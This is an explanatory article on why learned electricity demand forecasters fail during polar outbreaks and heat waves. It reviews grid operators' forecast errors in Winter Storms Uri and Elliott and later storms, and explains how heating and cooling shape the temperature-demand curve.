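# How learned electricity demand forecasters fail in extreme cold and heat

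## What does a load forecaster do, and what is a regime shift?

Load is the electricity demand on a grid at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Grid operators, utilities and power traders forecast it over several horizons. Forecasts for years ahead guide the building of power plants and lines. A short-term load forecast covers one hour to about a week ahead, and control room staff use it to run the grid from day to day. It usually comes from a learned forecaster, a model that engineers fit to data so that it predicts future load from weather, the calendar and past load.

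Learned load forecasters are accurate on ordinary days. They become unreliable during a regime shift, a change to conditions that are rare in the records or in which the relation learned from ordinary days no longer holds. Polar outbreaks and long heat waves can both cause one.

### Why operators need tomorrow's load today

Grids can store only a small part of the electricity that customers use, so generation has to match load at every moment. Some plants need several hours to start, and some must first obtain fuel, according to *Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2024), a chapter in a primer from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Operators therefore choose which plants to start the day before, which is called unit commitment. They consider each plant's cost, how fast it can change its output and how long it must run once it has started. They use the day-ahead forecast, which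 has one value for each hour of the next day, to work out how much the chosen plants must generate in total.

*Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Anastasio, 2020) describes the timetable at PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. PJM posts its forecast at 10:15 a.m., and the market for next-day power closes at 11:00. That market uses the amounts buyers bid for, not PJM's forecast. PJM uses its forecast at 2:15 p.m., when it checks with updated figures whether enough plants will be running, and it can repeat the check at 6:00 if the inputs have changed. The 2:15 check has to cover 6 p.m. the next day, almost 28 hours later. In New England, ISO-NE (2024) publishes forecasts at 5:30 and 9:30 a.m. and commits any extra plants at 5 p.m.

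An under-forecast is below the actual load, and an over-forecast is above it. In *Analysis of the value for unit commitment of improved load forecasts*, Hobbs, Jitprapaikulsarn and colleagues (1999) simulated both, with error patterns from a neural-network system that utilities were using. Under-forecasts meant buying expensive power from peaking plants (which run only when demand is high) or from the spot market. Over-forecasts raised start-up and fixed costs because too much capacity was running.

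In ordinary conditions, either error costs money. An under-forecast on a day when supply is already tight can have worse consequences. Alderete's *Day-ahead Summer Report information*, a note from California's grid operator, explains that the day-ahead process then commits too few plants, and operators have only a short window to start others. If that fails, they may have to shed load, deliberately cutting off customers because supply cannot meet demand. To guard against this, California's operators add a margin to the forecast when conditions look uncertain, based partly on a rough estimate of how high load could go in extreme weather. Alderete gives the example of a 2,000 MW adjustment in a selected hour.

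### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs are past load, weather and the calendar. For example, *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) uses twelve numbers for each hour. One is the load, four describe the weather (temperature, humidity, wind speed and sunshine), six describe the calendar, and one gives the share of demand that renewable plants serve. The calendar numbers mark weekends and holidays, and place the hour and the weekday each on a circle, so that eleven at night lies next to midnight. The model's input covers the last 168 hours, a full week, because electricity use repeats from week to week. For a day-ahead forecast, the model uses these 2,016 numbers to predict the load for each of the next 24 hours.

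That formula contains only hours that have already passed. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) also includes the weather and calendar of the hours to be predicted. Control rooms do the same, using forecast weather. PJM (2023) says it takes a weighted average of three commercial weather forecasts and adjusts the weights according to how well each has performed. Including future weather matters a good deal when a cold front is due tonight, because last week's temperatures may show no sign of it.

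Researchers therefore have to decide which weather data to use when they test a model. Ex-ante tests use the weather forecast that was available at the time, while ex-post tests use the weather that occurred, which operators could not have known in advance. Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, notes that most academic work is ex-post, largely because archived weather forecasts are hard to obtain. Ex-post tests still help researchers find the source of errors, because a model that does badly even with the true weather is itself at fault, whereas if it does badly only with the forecast weather, the weather forecast is at fault.

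### The main families of model

A regression on temperature and calendar variables gives each hour, weekday and month its own baseline and adds terms for temperature. These usually include the square and cube of temperature, so that the fitted curve can rise at both ends, as load does in cold and hot weather.

Similar-day matching searches the archive for past days with weather like tomorrow's and uses their load as the forecast, without using a curve. It needs a reasonably close match, and there may be none for a record-breaking day.

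Tree ensembles combine many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is it below 5 °C? is it a holiday?) that ends in a number. Gradient boosting, the method behind the widely used LightGBM, adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Recurrent networks process the hours in order and carry an internal state from one hour to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has gates that control how much of the old state it keeps at each step, which helps it preserve information over long sequences.

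Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, process each hour by computing a weighted combination of information from all the other hours in the input. Information about last Tuesday morning's load can therefore affect the forecast for next Tuesday morning without passing through every hour in between.

Most pretrained time-series models are also Transformers. Their developers train them on large collections of time series from many fields, including some synthetic series. A grid operator can then give the model its recent load data and get a forecast without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use.

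Hertel and colleagues compared ten methods on three datasets, one of them the load of TransnetBW, the transmission operator in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, with 2024 and 2025 as the test years. On the TransnetBW data, a standard Transformer had the lowest error for forecasts up to four days ahead. Its error was 59.6% lower than that of a baseline that copies the last day of the same type, but only 8.3% lower than that of the best non-Transformer network. These are ex-post results, and Hertel and colleagues warn that the errors may be unrealistically low for real use.

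Chronos-2, the pretrained model in that comparison, was the most accurate at two to six hours ahead but made large errors around holidays. It forecast too much load for Good Friday 2024, possibly because the previous public holiday had fallen on a Saturday and had no visible effect on demand. Its input is limited to 8,192 hours, or about 341 days, so it cannot include the same date a year earlier. Adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays reduced the error, but the deep networks trained on the grid's own data still did better.

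Control rooms rarely rely on one model. PJM describes a suite of eight: four neural networks, two similar-day methods and two blends that average several forecasts. Two of the neural networks are meant for sudden changes in the weather. PJM's dispatchers then modify the forecast throughout their shift, which Anastasio attributes to "experience and judgement". An operator's published forecast is therefore partly the work of people, and its error on a bad day is not a reliable measure of any single model.

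### How to measure a miss

The usual yardstick is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. With F for the forecast, A for the actual load and n for the number of hours or days under study, it is

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |F − A| / A

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a forecast 3% too high counts the same as one 3% too low. The signed error, F − A, is negative for an under-forecast and positive for an over-forecast. Under- and over-forecasts cause different problems, so an operator needs both the absolute and the signed error.

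A low average error can hide a large miss. In an invented example, a grid's daily peak is 50,000 MW on 29 days of a month, and the forecast misses by 500 MW, or 1%, each time. On the thirtieth day, a cold front pushes the peak to 70,000 MW, but the forecast is 59,500 MW. The under-forecast of 10,500 MW, or 15%, is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The MAPE for the month is still only 1.5%. If 15 of the small misses were too high and 14 too low, the average signed error is about −333 MW, which also looks harmless.

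Averaging over a year dilutes the error even more. A three-day cold spell covers 72 of the year's 8,760 hours. If the error averages 12% in those hours and 2% in the rest, the annual MAPE is 2.08%. Real errors vary in a similar way from month to month. The *load forecast error* page of RTO Insider, a trade outlet, puts PJM's peak-load error at 1.17% in November 2025 and reports relatively high errors, this time over-forecasts, during a winter storm two months later.

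### Polar outbreaks and heat domes

The polar vortex is a ring of strong winds in the stratosphere, high above the Arctic, around a large pool of very cold air. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, says people often confuse it with the polar jet stream, a band of wind lower down, in the layer where weather happens. While the vortex is strong, the jet stream tends to stay in the north, and the coldest air stays north of it. When the vortex weakens, shifts or splits, the jet stream often becomes very wavy, and polar air moves south into the middle latitudes. News reports call this a polar vortex intrusion, although the vortex itself stays in the stratosphere and what arrives is Arctic air near the ground.

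These outbreaks cover large areas. NOAA's *What's going on with the Polar Vortex?* reports record cold across the eastern half of the United States in early January 2014. According to UCAR, a consortium of universities for atmospheric research, the air can travel as far as Texas and the Gulf Coast, where hard frost is rare. An outbreak typically lasts from a few days to about two weeks. The vortex can take weeks or months to recover from a disruption like that of January 2021 (Local News Matters, 2021), and further outbreaks can follow in the meantime.

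A heat dome forms when an area of high pressure stays in place for an unusually long time. Air inside it sinks, which compresses and warms it. The sinking also suppresses cloud and rain, so the sun heats the ground day after day, and the hot air cannot easily escape. A dome can cover several US states or a large European country, and it commonly lasts several days to a few weeks. Heat waves can also arise without a dome or outlast one. The North American heat wave of 2012 ran from mid-June into August.

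The area that extreme weather covers and the time it lasts both affect the forecast. PJM forecasts its load in ten zones, and on a normal day an error in one zone may partly offset an error in another. When one air mass covers all ten, the errors are more likely to have the same sign and add up. Duration changes the model's input. A one-week input window contains almost only ordinary hours on the first morning of a cold spell, but is full of cold hours a week later.

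### Covariate shift and concept shift

A learned forecaster depends on both the range of its inputs and the relation between those inputs and the load staying roughly as they were in the training data.

In a covariate shift, the inputs move outside their usual range while the true relation between inputs and demand stays the same. Suppose a southern grid's records go down to −8 °C, and a cold snap brings −15 °C. Buildings lose heat and electric heaters work the same way as before, but the model has no data from which to estimate how much power the region will draw at −15 °C. Debnath and Mia describe extreme weather in these terms, as conditions that training data undersample.

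In a concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the load changes, so the same temperature on the same weekday now goes with a different load. The COVID-19 pandemic is a clear example. When offices and factories closed in the spring of 2020, demand shifted toward homes. According to FERC, US industrial demand fell by 8% that year and commercial demand by 6%, while residential demand rose by 1%. A model fitted to 2019 data would have made errors even in average weather.

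Concept shifts can also happen slowly, as customers install new appliances or solar panels. Hertel and colleagues retrained their models every month for this reason, and their retrained Transformer did better than one trained only once a year. Monthly retraining helps little in a cold spell, which may end before the next retraining.

An extreme event can bring both kinds of shift at once. The morning at −15 °C lies outside the records, and schools may also close that day, people may stay at home and the utility may ask its customers to save power. Which kind of shift a change counts as depends partly on the model's inputs. If the engineers added an input for school closures, some of the change in behaviour would become a covariate shift, but they would still need data from past closures on very cold days to fit its effect.

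## How far off have grid forecasts been in extreme weather?

US grid operators usually predict the next day's highest load to within 1 or 2%. In winter storms since 2021, some of their day-ahead forecasts have been 12 to 14% too low at the worst point.

Accounts of these storms often mix two kinds of forecast. A seasonal forecast, made months ahead, estimates the highest load of the coming winter or summer so that planners can check whether the region has enough power plants. It doesn't predict when that peak will occur, and it depends on assumptions about how cold or hot the season could get. A day-ahead forecast predicts load for particular hours using a weather forecast for those hours. A seasonal forecast can be far too low because planners assumed a mild winter, even when the day-ahead model works well. The opposite happened in PJM in December 2022, when the day-ahead forecast performed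 poorly but the seasonal forecast was adequate.

### Errors on ordinary days

Many operators try to keep their forecast error near or below 3%, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces grid reliability standards. PJM's error for the daily peak exceeded 3% on only one day between 1 and 23 December 2022. That day must have been the 23rd, when the storm arrived and PJM missed by more than 6%. The error was within the target on the 22 days before, as was RTO Insider's figure of 1.17% for November 2025.

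When grid operators' forecasts are wrong, they are usually too high. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy told S&P Global (2023) that operators tend to overestimate demand because a high forecast leads the day-ahead process to commit more plants. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, also described its day-ahead forecast as usually higher than the actual load. An 8% under-forecast in a storm therefore occurs even though the operator had reason to aim high.

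### Texas, February 2021

Winter Storm Uri brought days of freezing weather to Texas and the south-central United States. ERCOT's seasonal forecast had put the winter peak near 58 GW, but load reached about 69 GW before the operator began cutting customers off. The forecast was about 16% too low.

ERCOT had also prepared an extreme scenario for the season. *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) cites a study which found that the winter's highest demand exceeded that scenario by 15 GW, or 22%. These figures imply a scenario of about 68 GW and a demand of about 83 GW. Because 83 GW is far more than the grid ever delivered, it must be an estimate of what customers would have used without power cuts. The 11 GW gap between 58 and 69 GW does not rely on such an estimate, but it leaves out the demand that ERCOT could not serve.

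The same study estimated that, in 2021, Texas temperatures had just under a one-in-five chance of pushing demand past ERCOT's extreme scenarios. If that is right, the weather could easily produce the demand that planners treated as extreme. The problem would then be mostly the choice of scenario, which a better day-ahead model would not have corrected.

The day-ahead forecasts were too low as well. The largest day-ahead under-forecast by any grid operator during Uri was 11.8%, according to FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025), which also reviews earlier storms.

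Forecast errors were a smaller problem than failing power plants. At the worst point, 61,305 MW of generation was unavailable across the region. Operators shed more than 20,000 MW of load, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days. Perfect forecasts would have given operators more warning, but the plants would still have been frozen. Once the cuts began, the recorded load was lower than what customers wanted to use, which makes it a poor record of demand for training models.

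### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott is the best-documented case. On 14 December, the US National Weather Service warned that much of the country east of the Rockies faced a high risk of severe cold from the 22nd to the 25th. PJM's forecasters emailed the control room about blizzards and extreme cold on the 19th. Operators knew the cold was coming but underestimated how much electricity people would use.

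The cold arrived fast. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the temperature fell from 49 °F to 7 °F (9 °C to −14 °C) by 23 December. Parts of PJM's territory cooled by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours, beating the previous record drop of 22 °F from the polar outbreak of January 2014. Load in the US part of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern half of the country, rose by 132,000 MW in 14 hours.

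FERC and NERC examined eight operators' forecasts for the peaks of 23 and 24 December, made four, three, two and one days ahead. The average absolute error was 11.25% for the 23rd and 8.51% for the 24th. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high, whereas about half would have been if the errors had been random. The operators shared a bias toward forecasting too little demand, which leaves a grid short of plants.

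The forecasts generally improved as the day came closer. *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'* (Willson, 2023) reports that PJM's first forecast for the 23rd was 14% too low. Several utilities in the Southeast also forecast demand around 10% or more too low in the days before the storm. ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott*, a consultancy's review, gives a shortfall of around 10% for Duke Energy Carolinas. Lead time matters when comparing these figures, because a 14% error several days ahead leaves time for corrections, while a day-ahead error directly affects unit commitment.

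The table lists forecast and actual peaks for three large grid operators, with signed errors as shares of the actual load. MISO, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, runs a grid from the upper Midwest to Louisiana.

| Operator and day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | −8.0% | S&P Global |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | −5.6% | S&P Global |
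| PJM, 23 December | 127,000 | 136,010 | −6.6% | PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) |
| PJM, 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | −7.2% | PJM |

PJM's actual peaks include an estimate of the load that customers cut at the operator's request. Press reports in spring 2023 put the peak on the 23rd higher, at about 140,500 MW, but PJM used 136,010 MW in its full analysis that July.

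#### How PJM arrived at its forecasts

PJM starts its forecast six days ahead, when it starts receiving hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations. Ten months after the storm, PJM described a suite of models that included neural networks and similar-day methods and learned from three years of data. Support staff review the models' recent performance, recommend changes and agree on the final forecast with the dispatchers.

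On 22 December, the staff and dispatchers raised the forecast for the next day's peak from 124,600 to 127,000 MW. The actual peak was 136,010 MW. The original forecast was 8.4% too low, and their change removed about a fifth of that error.

The forecast team's judgement made the next day's forecast worse. On the morning of the 23rd, load was running below the forecast, and the team concluded that the holiday was holding demand down and would continue to do so on the 24th. They lowered the forecast peak for the 24th from a preliminary 124,000 MW to 121,723 MW. But the temperature kept falling on the 23rd and load kept rising. Load averaged 119,375 MW between three and four in the afternoon and had risen by more than 16,000 MW by the evening peak. On the 24th it reached 131,113 MW, which made the final forecast 7.2% too low. The preliminary forecast would have been 5.4% too low.

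The team's mistake was reasonable because demand usually falls on holidays, when schools and businesses close, and load on the morning of the 23rd, before most of the cold arrived, seemed to fit that pattern. Overnight into the 24th, even the lowest load was higher than the peak on any 24 December of the previous ten years.

#### How operators explained the miss

PJM attributed the error mainly to the extreme weather and the holiday. The temperatures were outside the range in its training data, which ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022. The storm also brought a very fast temperature drop, strong wind, ice and snow, all unusually early in the winter. The training data contained no examples of this combination on a holiday weekend.

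Sotkiewicz (2023) lists PJM's ten highest winter peaks before 23 December, all of them higher than that day's peak. Four came in January 2014, including 142,980 MW on the evening of the 7th. The most recent was on 31 January 2019, a few months before the training period began, so PJM's models had not been trained on any of the ten days.

PJM's seasonal forecast, made with a method designed for long-range planning, came closer to the 23 December peak than its day-ahead process did with a weather forecast for the next day. The seasonal forecast gave a "50/50" winter peak of 136,867 MW, a level that load has an even chance of exceeding, based on normal winter weather. This was within 1% of the load on 23 December, though part of that accuracy was luck, since a seasonal forecast does not have to predict the day of the peak. After the storm, PJM began running its planning model, which has a longer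 history and works differently, alongside its operational models, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations*.

PJM also considered whether many homes had switched to electric heating since the training period, which would have been a concept shift. Its staff checked federal heating statistics and found no change large enough to explain the under-forecast.

Other operators had similar difficulties. A MISO spokesperson told S&P Global that no December day in MISO's historical data came close to the temperatures expected for the 23rd. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid on the central plains, had a forecast error of 9%. It lacked data on how extreme wind chill affects load. Snow and ice that were expected but did not come may also have lowered its models' forecasts.

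New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, did much better. It predicted the peak almost exactly but was less accurate at other hours. A spokesperson said that New Englanders rely less on electricity for heating, and that temperatures there may have been closer to normal, which would have given the models more comparable past days. Both explanations are plausible, but one storm is not enough to tell which mattered more.

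Texas also had a problem with its software. ERCOT's main forecasting system, made by Itron, was upgraded on 6 December. ERCOT said the new version counted the effect of holidays twice and so predicted too little load. Itron replied that the software was not at fault, and that ERCOT had not had time to test the new features thoroughly and chose to use other forecasts during the storm. The models in the backup system, made by General Electric, took weather data from only one provider. An ERCOT forecaster said this led to larger errors than the Itron models would have made.

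The weather forecasts for Texas were also wrong about when the front would arrive and how strong it would be, and they changed a good deal from one run to the next, according to ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023). So at least three things contributed to the 8% error in the table: the weather forecasts, the software and the operator's decision about which system to trust.

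#### What the errors did to the grid

Operators in the Southeast shed more than 5,400 MW of load at different times during Elliott, the largest controlled cut in the history of the Eastern Interconnection. PJM shed no load. It had planned for about 158,000 MW of available capacity on the 23rd, about 31,000 MW more than its forecast peak. The forecast error used up about 9,000 MW of that margin. Plant failures took away far more, with about 47,000 MW of PJM's generation unexpectedly out of service on the morning of the 24th.

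The two problems may have been linked. Kavulla told Willson that the owner of a gas plant is less likely to buy fuel in advance when forecast demand is modest. If so, a low forecast can also reduce supply. Plant owners have an interest in this argument, because many of them faced fines for not running. However, FERC and NERC did find that many gas plants had not arranged fuel in advance and could not get any by the time operators called on them.

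### January 2024 and January 2025

Operators changed their methods after Elliott, and some of their forecasts improved. In the area coordinated by Southern Company, the day-ahead forecast error at peak demand fell from 4.7% in Elliott to 1.69% in January 2024 and 0.5% in January 2025. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal utility, cut its error from 4.25% in Elliott to 2.73% in January 2025. One utility in the Carolinas cut its error from 10% to less than 0.5%.

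The largest errors have not fallen as steadily. According to FERC and NERC, the largest under-forecast by any operator rose from 12.5% during Elliott to 14% during the storms of January 2024. In January 2025, the largest under-forecasts ranged from 2.7% to 9.2% across ten operators and coordinating bodies. At the time of peak demand, all ten had forecast errors within 3%.

Forecasts may have improved less than the drop from 14% to 9.2% suggests. The earlier figures are for single balancing authorities, the bodies that match supply and demand in one area. The 2025 figures are for ten participants, some of which coordinate several balancing authorities. Errors in neighbouring areas partly cancel, so a group's worst error is often smaller than a single member's.

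Demand was also easier to forecast in the later storms because temperatures fell less sharply than during Elliott. FERC and NERC averaged the largest 12-hour temperature drops at weather stations in each region. In the Southeast, the average was 35 °F during Elliott, 19 °F in January 2024 and 18 °F in the main storms of January 2025. In the region that includes much of PJM's territory, it was 37 °F during Elliott and 18 °F in 2025. PJM, ISO-NE and New York's operator all described conditions in January 2025 as cold but much like a winter without a major storm.

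High demand alone did not cause large errors that month. PJM set a new winter record of about 145,000 MW, roughly 9,000 MW above its Elliott peak, and its errors stayed between 0.17% and 3.54%. The largest error came on Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a public holiday, and PJM attributed it to school and business closures and changes in people's behavior. Most operators under-forecast demand the most early in a storm, while the weather was getting worse. Errors during Elliott were also larger on December 23 than on December 24. This suggests that demand is harder to forecast during a rapid change in weather than during a long period of cold.

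The small errors of January 2025 show that current methods can handle a record load when cold arrives fairly slowly, but not how they would have done during Elliott. A fair test would rerun the new models on the days before Elliott, using only the data and weather forecasts available then.

Southern Company's coordinators considered staff experience the biggest reason their forecasts improved, although they had also added wind speed to the models. PJM took what it called a risk-based approach to its load forecast, which led to some over-forecasts, and it over-forecast again in the storm of January 2026. An operator that has just been through an embarrassing shortage may well prefer over-forecasting to under-forecasting.

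### Averages and large misses

Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for both FERC and the Texas utility regulator, told S&P Global that judging forecasts by MAPE is "wholly inappropriate" because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". She also said that the industry has no standards for forecast accuracy and should have some.

PJM's figures support her. Its forecasts of the daily peak were off by 6.6% and 7.2% on two days of December 2022. If the error had been 1.2% on the other 29 days, the monthly average would have been about 1.6%. That would be well within the 3% target, even though PJM had to ask its customers to use less electricity that month.

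The mean error is still useful, because small errors cost money every day. It is also calculated from many days, while the largest error may come from a single hour. An operator's largest error could be small one year simply because no storm came.

The importance of a miss also depends on when it happens and how much spare capacity is available. An under-forecast of 9% in the middle of the night may do no harm if plenty of plants are running, while one of 3% at the evening peak can use up the last of the reserves. In January 2025, the operators' largest percentage errors did not come at peak demand, and nobody had to shed load. A standard based on Silverstein's advice would therefore need to include the direction of each miss, how far ahead the operator made the forecast and how much spare capacity was left at the time.

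### Heat waves

The errors above all come from winter, so they do not show how well operators forecast load in extreme heat. Comparing the two would require day-ahead forecasts and actual loads from heat waves, measured in the same way. *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting* says only that traditional methods struggled to predict demand during the Pacific Northwest heat wave of June 2021, and gives no error to compare with the 8% in Texas or the 6.6% in PJM.

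Errors may be smaller in summer. PJM's highest loads typically come then, so even three years of training data include three summers with high demand. A heat dome also builds and persists over several days, so a forecaster can learn from the first hot afternoon before the next one. The front in Elliott, by contrast, lowered temperatures by 29 °F in half a day.

In hot weather, though, an error in the temperature forecast can cause a large error in the load forecast. PJM found that its load was most sensitive to temperature on hot days, when each additional degree Fahrenheit added about 2,600 MW. A temperature forecast that is 3 °F too low could then make the load forecast 7,800 MW too low, which is about 5% of a load of 150,000 MW. That is not far below PJM's error on the first day of Elliott, and it could happen even if customers behaved as usual and the load model worked correctly.

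Published summer forecasts may also include a deliberate margin like the one Alderete describes in California. If a forecast with 2,000 MW of added margin turns out 1,000 MW too high, the original forecast was 1,000 MW too low. Anyone comparing forecast errors in heat and cold would need the forecasts both with and without the margin.

### How much of the error comes from the models?

The learned models contributed to the forecast errors during Elliott. The best evidence comes from backcasts, tests that some operators ran after the storm. FERC and NERC found that the load forecasts in these tests were still wrong. Better temperature forecasts would have helped, but the models also misestimated how much electricity people use in such weather.

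Most of the eight operators trained their models on only three years of data. One of them faced temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows and had no comparable loads in its sample. The data were as much a limit as the method, since a regression, a neural network and a similar-day search would all have had little to learn from. The limit was also partly the result of a human decision to use a three-year period.

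People also changed the forecasts, with mixed results. PJM's staff reduced the error for 23 December, but the final forecast for the 24th was further off than the preliminary one. Two other operators, Santee Cooper in South Carolina and the Kentucky utilities LG&E and KU, added an allowance for possible forecast error and had the lowest average errors of the eight for the 24th. Operators can add such an allowance without improving the model if they believe its forecast is likely to be too low, but it would have made the forecast worse in a storm where demand stayed moderate.

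A published error of 6.6% or 8% therefore cannot be divided neatly between the model, the weather forecast and the staff without the model's unadjusted output, the weather forecast it used and a record of each later change. PJM's original figure of 124,600 MW for 23 December is probably the closest thing to a model forecast that it published for Elliott, but staff may already have adjusted it.

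## How does demand respond to extreme cold and heat?

Electricity demand is lowest in mild weather and rises as the weather gets colder or hotter. Plotted against outdoor temperature, demand forms a rough U called the temperature-demand curve. The curve's steepness at any point is the temperature sensitivity, the number of megawatts that one more degree of cold or heat adds. Both arms of the U get steeper away from the middle, at least up to a point, so one more degree adds much more demand in extreme weather than in spring.

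How demand responds to temperature depends on the heating and cooling equipment people own. Cold raises electricity demand a lot only where many people heat with electricity. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) shows that load is highly sensitive to temperature in France, where electric heating is common, and much less so in Germany. New York has many air conditioners, but many of its buildings still use gas or oil for heat. Its summer peaks from 2000 to 2019 ranged from 28,138 to 35,262 MW, while its winter peaks never exceeded 25,738 MW, according to *Load Forecast Uncertainty Modeling* (2021), a report by the state's grid operator, NYISO.

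### Heating and the cold side of the curve

A building loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. A home kept at 21 °C loses about twice as much heat when it is 1 °C outside as when it is 11 °C. In mild weather, sunshine, appliances and people's bodies replace the lost heat, so heating comes on only when the outdoor temperature is some way below the thermostat setting.

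The simplest electric heater is a resistance element, which turns each kilowatt-hour of electricity into a kilowatt-hour of heat. A thermostat switches it on and off. If the heater can supply 10 kW and the home is losing 4 kW, it runs about 40% of the time. One home's heating load jumps between zero and 10 kW, but the total across a million homes is smooth because their heaters switch at different moments. Each further degree of cold adds about the same amount to this total until some heaters run continuously. Those homes start to get colder, and people may plug in portable heaters. PJM's *Load Forecasting & Weather* (2019), a training course for operators, lists portable heaters and strip heaters, a type of resistance heater, among the largest sources of demand in cold weather.

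A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from the outdoor air into the home, so it can deliver more heat than the electricity it consumes. The ratio of heat delivered to electricity consumed is its coefficient of performance. In cold weather, the home needs more heat, and the pump has to extract it from colder air, which lowers both its efficiency and the maximum heat it can supply.

At 5 °F (−15 °C) and below, current air-source heat pumps produce only 40 to 80% of the heat they can produce at 45 to 50 °F, according to *NYISO's Building Electrification Forecast for New York State* (Maniaci, 2023). Maniaci assumes a coefficient of performance of 2.5 over the heating season but 1.65 at the winter peak, so the same amount of heat takes about 50% more electricity at the peak than the seasonal average.

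Below a certain temperature, a heat pump can't supply enough heat, and a backup heater, in many homes a resistance element, has to help. For a typical system in Albany, Maniaci puts this temperature at 20 °F (−7 °C). At −3 °F (−19 °C), the temperature for which engineers size heating systems there, the heat pump provides 6 kW, the outdoor air another 2 kW and the backup 12 kW.

The backup greatly increases the load. As the outdoor temperature falls from 20 °F to −3 °F, the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature grows by only about half, but the system's demand nearly triples, from about 6 kW when the backup starts to about 17 kW at the winter peak. Forecasters have little data from this part of the curve. In the winter Maniaci modelled, the backup ran for about 650 hours, but the temperature was at or below −1 °F (−18 °C) for only 20.

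Homes differ in size and insulation, so their backup heaters start at different temperatures. The curve for a whole region therefore steepens gradually as more of these heaters switch on. How quickly it steepens depends on the mix of resistance heaters, heat pumps and gas furnaces, which a grid operator's load data don't directly record.

### Cooling and the hot side of the curve

Air conditioners respond to heat in much the same way. As the outdoor temperature rises, more heat enters the building and the thermostat keeps the air conditioner on for a larger part of each hour. The air conditioner also becomes less efficient because it has to push heat into hotter air. Some people leave theirs off until the weather is very hot, so the number in use also grows. All of these effects make the curve steeper.

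When it is hot enough, an air conditioner runs continuously. More heat then makes the room warmer but adds little to the load. When many units reach this limit, the region's load rises more slowly with temperature, which NYISO calls saturation.

NYISO fitted a cubic curve to daily peak load on summer weekdays in 2013, the year of New York's record peak, using each day's highest temperature. The curve's slope is about 310 MW per °F at 70 °F (21 °C), reaches a maximum of 655 MW per °F at 87 °F (31 °C), and falls by a tenth to about 590 MW per °F at 95 °F (35 °C). NYISO had added back the load that customers cut on request, so those cuts don't explain the decline. The data suggest that saturation had begun by 95 °F, although load was still rising fast and the hot end of the curve is based on few days.

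In *Asymmetrical response of California electricity demand to summer-time temperature variation*, Kumar, Rachunok and colleagues (2020) found that high residential demand was more sensitive to temperature than average demand. Models that ignore this difference can underestimate high demand by 37 to 43%. That figure applies only to the part of residential demand that depends on the climate, so the error in total load would be much smaller.

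The two findings can both be right. Saturation limits how much power a given set of air conditioners can draw, but hotter weather may also lead people to turn on units that were off before. Load should level off at a lower temperature in a region where most homes use air conditioning every summer day than in one where many people use it only during heat waves. A forecaster can't assume that every grid's load levels off at the same temperature.

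It is also hard to say in general whether cold or heat affects demand more. Nam and Seo (2025), in *Nonlinear Temperature Sensitivity of Residential Electricity Demand*, studied South Korean homes from 1999 to 2023. They related each month's demand to the full distribution of that month's hourly temperatures, because an average can hide a few very cold days. Demand responded more nonlinearly to cold waves than to heat waves, but heat-wave shocks had a stronger incremental effect. The demand data are monthly and cover only homes, so they can't show how load behaves at the peak hour.

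### Why the same temperature can bring different loads

In cold weather, wind matters most after temperature. It forces cold air through gaps in buildings and carries heat away from the walls, so heaters have to run longer. The manual for PJM's long-term load forecast, PJM (2026), includes a simple adjustment for wind above 10 miles per hour:

adjusted temperature = temperature − 0.5 × (wind speed − 10)

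PJM's formula adjusts temperature for wind. At 20 °F with a wind of 30 miles per hour, the adjusted temperature is 10 °F, so a model that uses only the thermometer reading would treat that day as 10 °F milder than the formula does.

In hot weather, humidity plays a similar part. An air conditioner also removes water vapour from the air, which takes energy, and people feel hotter when sweat evaporates slowly. The same manual combines temperature and humidity into one index. For temperatures of 58 °F and above, it is

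index = temperature − 0.55 × (1 − relative humidity) × (temperature − 58)

with relative humidity as a fraction between 0 and 1. At 90 °F, the index is 79.4 with 40% humidity and 84.7 with 70%. At 40% humidity, the temperature would have to reach about 98 °F to give the same index as the humid 90 °F day.

*The critical role of humidity in modeling summer electricity demand* (Maia-Silva, Kumar and Nateghi, 2020) compares two models fitted to residential demand in each of 48 US states, one using only air temperature and one that could also use measures of humidity and heat stress. The second model was more accurate in 35 states. In high-demand states such as California and Texas, projections from temperature alone underestimated cooling demand by as much as 10 to 15%.

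The extra measures reduced the error more when demand was high. In Texas, the reduction was 8.5% for typical demand and 21.1% for demand near the top of its range. These results come from monthly data, so they are of little use for estimating hourly errors in a heat wave. They do suggest that a model without humidity will tend to underestimate demand in muggy heat, when operators have the least room for error.

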